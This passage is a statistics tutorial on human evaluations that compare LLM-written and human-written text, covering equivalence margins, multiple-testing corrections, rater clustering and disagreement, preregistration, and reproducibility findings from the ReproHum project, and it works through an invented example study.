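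*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), from a different field, has a more precise result comparing ratings of a small audio model with ratings of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.115 points with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, just inside the equivalence margin of 0.25. With a standard error of 0.083, the interval would have crossed the margin. Clustered ratings with a design effect of about 1.5 would raise the standard error that much, so researchers who ignore clustering can claim equivalence that their data don't support.

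### Choosing the margin

A team that chooses its margin after seeing the data can make almost any result count as equivalence. With a margin of 0.6, for example, the invented result would qualify. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to determine the smallest effect size of interest, on which the margin is based.

The most convincing way to choose the margin is to tie it to a decision, as the editor's threshold does, but many studies inform no particular decision. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reports margins of 5 and 7. On the invented ratings, 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.21 points. Expressing margins in standard deviations makes them comparable across scales, but it doesn't show that readers would ignore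 a difference of that size.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, bases its margin on how much agreement already varies among people. The invented team could adapt the idea by measuring how far apart two groups of its freelancers typically score. If their averages differed by 0.4 points, the team could set the margin at half that, 0.2. If the freelancers' quality varies widely, though, the margin will be wide and a poor model could pass.

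When raters can call two texts a tie, a small overall difference may hide a clear preference among the remaining pairs. *TextSeal* (2026) compares LLM answers with and without a watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-made. Raters showed no significant preference (p = 0.54), but the paper does not rely on this result alone. It adds an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, counting ties in the total. Suppose raters called 80% of pairs a tie, preferred one version in 12% and the other in 8%. The difference is only four points, yet where raters had a preference, they chose the first version 60% of the time. A study should therefore report the share of ties along with the difference.

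### "Largely indistinguishable" stories

Tutone and colleagues describe their human and model stories as largely indistinguishable in quality, because nine of eleven dimensions showed no significant difference. The averages and standard errors they report are enough to calculate approximate 90% intervals. Here are five of the nine:

| Dimension | Model minus human | p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
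| Originality | 0.05 | 0.845 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.542 | −0.11 to 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.569 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.271 | −0.34 to 0.08 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.203 | −0.05 to 0.41 |

With a margin of 0.3, only originality and usefulness pass the equivalence test, and the other four nonsignificant dimensions fail. Creativity fails although its p-value in the test for a difference is higher than that of usefulness. With 441 ratings, or 2.21 per story, the study had only about an even chance of establishing equivalence on a typical dimension, even if the sources were exactly equal. It still shows that large differences between these two sets of stories are unlikely.

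### Several dimensions, several chances

If a study tests five independent dimensions at the 0.05 level and the sources do not differ on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If a study tests eleven dimensions at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 43% when the tests are independent. Raters' scores on different dimensions usually rise and fall together, which lowers this chance, but it stays above 5%.

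Holm's correction keeps the overall risk at 5%, whether or not the dimensions are related. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that misses its cut-off, and everything after it counts as nonsignificant too. Suppose that a larger follow-up by the invented team gave these results:

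| Dimension | p-value | Holm's cut-off | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Clarity | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Relevance | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| Fluency | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Interest | 0.400 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, the team would have reported four differences. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.010, only the difference in informativeness would have been significant.

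After Holm's correction, neither of the two significant differences in the story ratings remains significant. The smallest of the eleven p-values, 0.005 for elaboration, is just above the first cut-off of 0.0045. The models scored higher on ten of the eleven dimensions, but this is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the same readers scored the same stories on every dimension.

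The team does not need to correct for multiple tests if it names one main dimension in advance and treats the rest as exploratory. It also does not need to if it will claim success only when every dimension is significant, because one false positive would not be enough for the claim.

### Small differences and divided raters

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 researchers in language processing each compared 20 pairs of passages. Each pair had a human original and a version that GPT-3.5 had been told to improve. The researchers rated clarity and three other qualities on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favour the edited version.

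| Quality | Mean | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 | 0.000 | −0.38 |
| Excitement | −0.25 | 0.000 | −0.26 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 | 0.019 | −0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 | 0.054 | −0.10 |

The difference in authenticity is significant, even after Holm's correction, and the difference in trustworthiness is not. But the two effects are nearly the same size, so it would be wrong to conclude that editing affected only authenticity. Both effects are very small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

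The statistical significance of the difference in authenticity is doubtful too. The test statistics are consistent with treating the 400 ratings as independent, but only 20 people gave them. If differences in personal taste accounted for a tenth of the variance, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The t for authenticity would then fall from 2.3 to about 1.4, which is not significant, while the t for clarity would fall from 7.5 to 4.4, which still is.

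Tastes clearly varied, as some raters strongly favoured the human texts on trustworthiness and authenticity and others strongly favoured the edited ones. An average near zero can come from people who see no difference or from two groups who disagree. If eleven raters averaged −1 and nine averaged +1, the overall mean would be −0.10, about what the study found for these two qualities. A journal deciding whether to allow LLM editing would want to know which was the case.

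The mixed model in the invented study estimates this kind of disagreement. Its average gap was 0.69 on the latent scale, and the standard deviation of raters' taste for each source was 0.45, so the gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.45 × √2 ≈ 0.64. On these figures, about 14% of raters find the freelancers' answers clearer on average:

P(Z < −0.69 / 0.64) ≈ 0.14

Counting the raters who scored the human texts higher would exaggerate how much raters disagree. Each rater read only five answers from each source, so about a third would score the human texts higher by chance even if all raters had the same taste.

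Raters can also disagree in a study that finds no overall difference. Loth and colleagues report that participants who said they were more familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35), which fits poorly with a flat claim that people cannot tell the source. Loth and colleagues also sort participants into "Skeptics", who distrust everything, and "Believers", who trust most things. This is weaker evidence, because the clustering method would produce groups even if trust varied smoothly.

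### Is easy reading rated as quality?

Raters may give higher scores to text that is easier to read. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the story's words poorly. Readers rated stories with higher perplexity slightly lower, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. They also rated stories with more repetitive sentence structure as more elaborate (0.29). These correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The negative correlations with perplexity also appear among the human stories alone, so they are not just a result of model stories being more predictable.

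Raters found GPT-3.5's versions of the scientific passages clearer, even though they had longer and more complex words and more elaborate syntax. The ratings as a whole favoured LLM writing, but the five raters interviewed afterwards were generally negative about it. Most of them had also tried to guess which text was the LLM's, so their beliefs about authorship may have affected the ratings.

The invented team asked only how easy each answer was to understand, so a significant result would not show that the model's answers were better. To find out whether raters miss mistakes in smooth prose, the team could plant an error in some answers from each source and check whether the ratings of those answers fall. If they don't, high ratings are little evidence of accuracy.

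### Which models, prompts and readers does a result cover?

Even if the differences in the creativity study had been clearly significant, they would not have justified a claim as broad as "readers preferred AI stories". The model stories came from five systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 stories each, so the study provides little evidence about any one of them. All five used default settings and the same instructions, which asked for 200 to 500 words. The human and model stories also answered different sets of prompts, so part of any difference in ratings could come from the premises.

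Translation may also have made the human and LLM stories more alike. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% of the 115 participants were native speakers of Italian. Those who chose Italian compared stories the models had written in Italian with human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro, so both were in a model's wording.

The scientific passages came mostly from the introductions of 2022 papers on language processing, and the raters worked in that field. The researchers picked the 200 pairs from the 300 in which the edited version differed most from the original, so an ordinary edit would probably change readers' opinions less.

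GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A team can update a result like this by repeating the comparison with a new model on the same prompts. It can reuse the human texts, but raters should score them again alongside the new model's texts, because a new group of raters may be stricter than the last.

The hypothetical team could make a claim only about its own model and instructions, answers of 150 to 200 words to general-interest questions, the freelancers it hired, and online raters who regularly read such articles.

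### Preregistration and reporting

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The invented team's plan would include the exclusion rules and analyses it has already chosen, name clarity as the only main dimension, and set the equivalence margin. Readers can then check whether the team changed the plan after seeing the ratings. The team can still explore the data, for example by comparing older and younger raters, as long as it labels the results as exploratory. Preregistration does not fix design problems such as a small sample of 30 prompts. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends preregistration, more piloting, more careful programming and correcting errors after publication.

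Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 details that readers need to repeat a human evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these details. The median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13, even though any mention of a detail counted. While 98% of papers named the qualities that people judged, only about half included the instructions, 29% mentioned pay and 19% discussed the limitations of the human evaluation.

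The researchers show that the main details fit in one paragraph by writing one about their own work, although its agreement figures differ from those in their methods section. The invented team's version might read:

> We compared 30 answers by freelance writers with 30 by one LLM (name, version, settings and date in the appendix). The freelancers and the LLM answered the same questions in 150 to 200 words of plain text, and we kept the LLM's first answer of that length. We recruited 66 adults through Prolific who read general-interest articles at least weekly, paid them $5 each, and excluded six under preregistered rules. Each remaining rater read answers to ten different questions, five from each source, without knowing who wrote them. They rated how easy each answer was to understand on a five-point scale with every point labelled. Mean ratings were 3.69 for the LLM and 3.40 for the freelancers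 (difference 0.29, 90% CI 0.02 to 0.56, adjusted for clustering by text). We can conclude neither that the ratings differ nor that they are equivalent within our margin of 0.3 points.

### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries try to repeat published human evaluations of language technology. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated that only 5% of such evaluations could be repeated from public information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. The 5% estimate came from papers published between 2018 and 2022. When they checked 20 more papers, chosen at random, they again found that 5%, or one paper, could be repeated from public information.

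*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's attempt to get the missing details. The team asked for information about 116 papers and received replies for 39% of them, but enough information to continue for only 20. The most common problem among those who replied was that they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. The team then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Across the project, the problems included reporting mistakes, script errors and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. The team gave up its plan to repeat the originals exactly and decided to correct and standardise each experiment, run it twice and compare the two new results.

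None of the earlier repeats that Belz and colleagues reviewed put all the systems in the same order as the original on every quality. One repeat, which used five evaluators instead of three, exactly reversed the order for grammaticality and for preservation of meaning. Simple judgements varied less than complex ones. Scores differed by about 6% between the original and the repeat when people sorted texts into two categories, and by about 15% when they rated clarity. A shift in scores does little harm if it affects every system equally, but a change in order changes the conclusion about which system is better.

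Later repeats have had mixed results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations of fact-checks for each of 40 claims, and the results supported the original paper's main conclusions. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce judgements of the fluency of generated text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants, so they could not easily tell whether the original result was wrong or their own conditions were different.

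Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can give different results because they sample different texts or raters. If the invented team repeated its study with new prompts, answers and raters, the two gaps would typically differ by 0.165 × √2 ≈ 0.23 points. Based only on the first result, the repeat would have about a 44% chance of a significant difference in the model's favour and about an 11% chance of the freelancers scoring higher. Comparing the two confidence intervals is therefore more informative than checking whether both p-values fall below 0.05.

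The invented team puts its 60 answers, the questionnaire exactly as raters saw it, the anonymised ratings and the analysis code in a public archive, so that another team can repeat the study without contacting the first.
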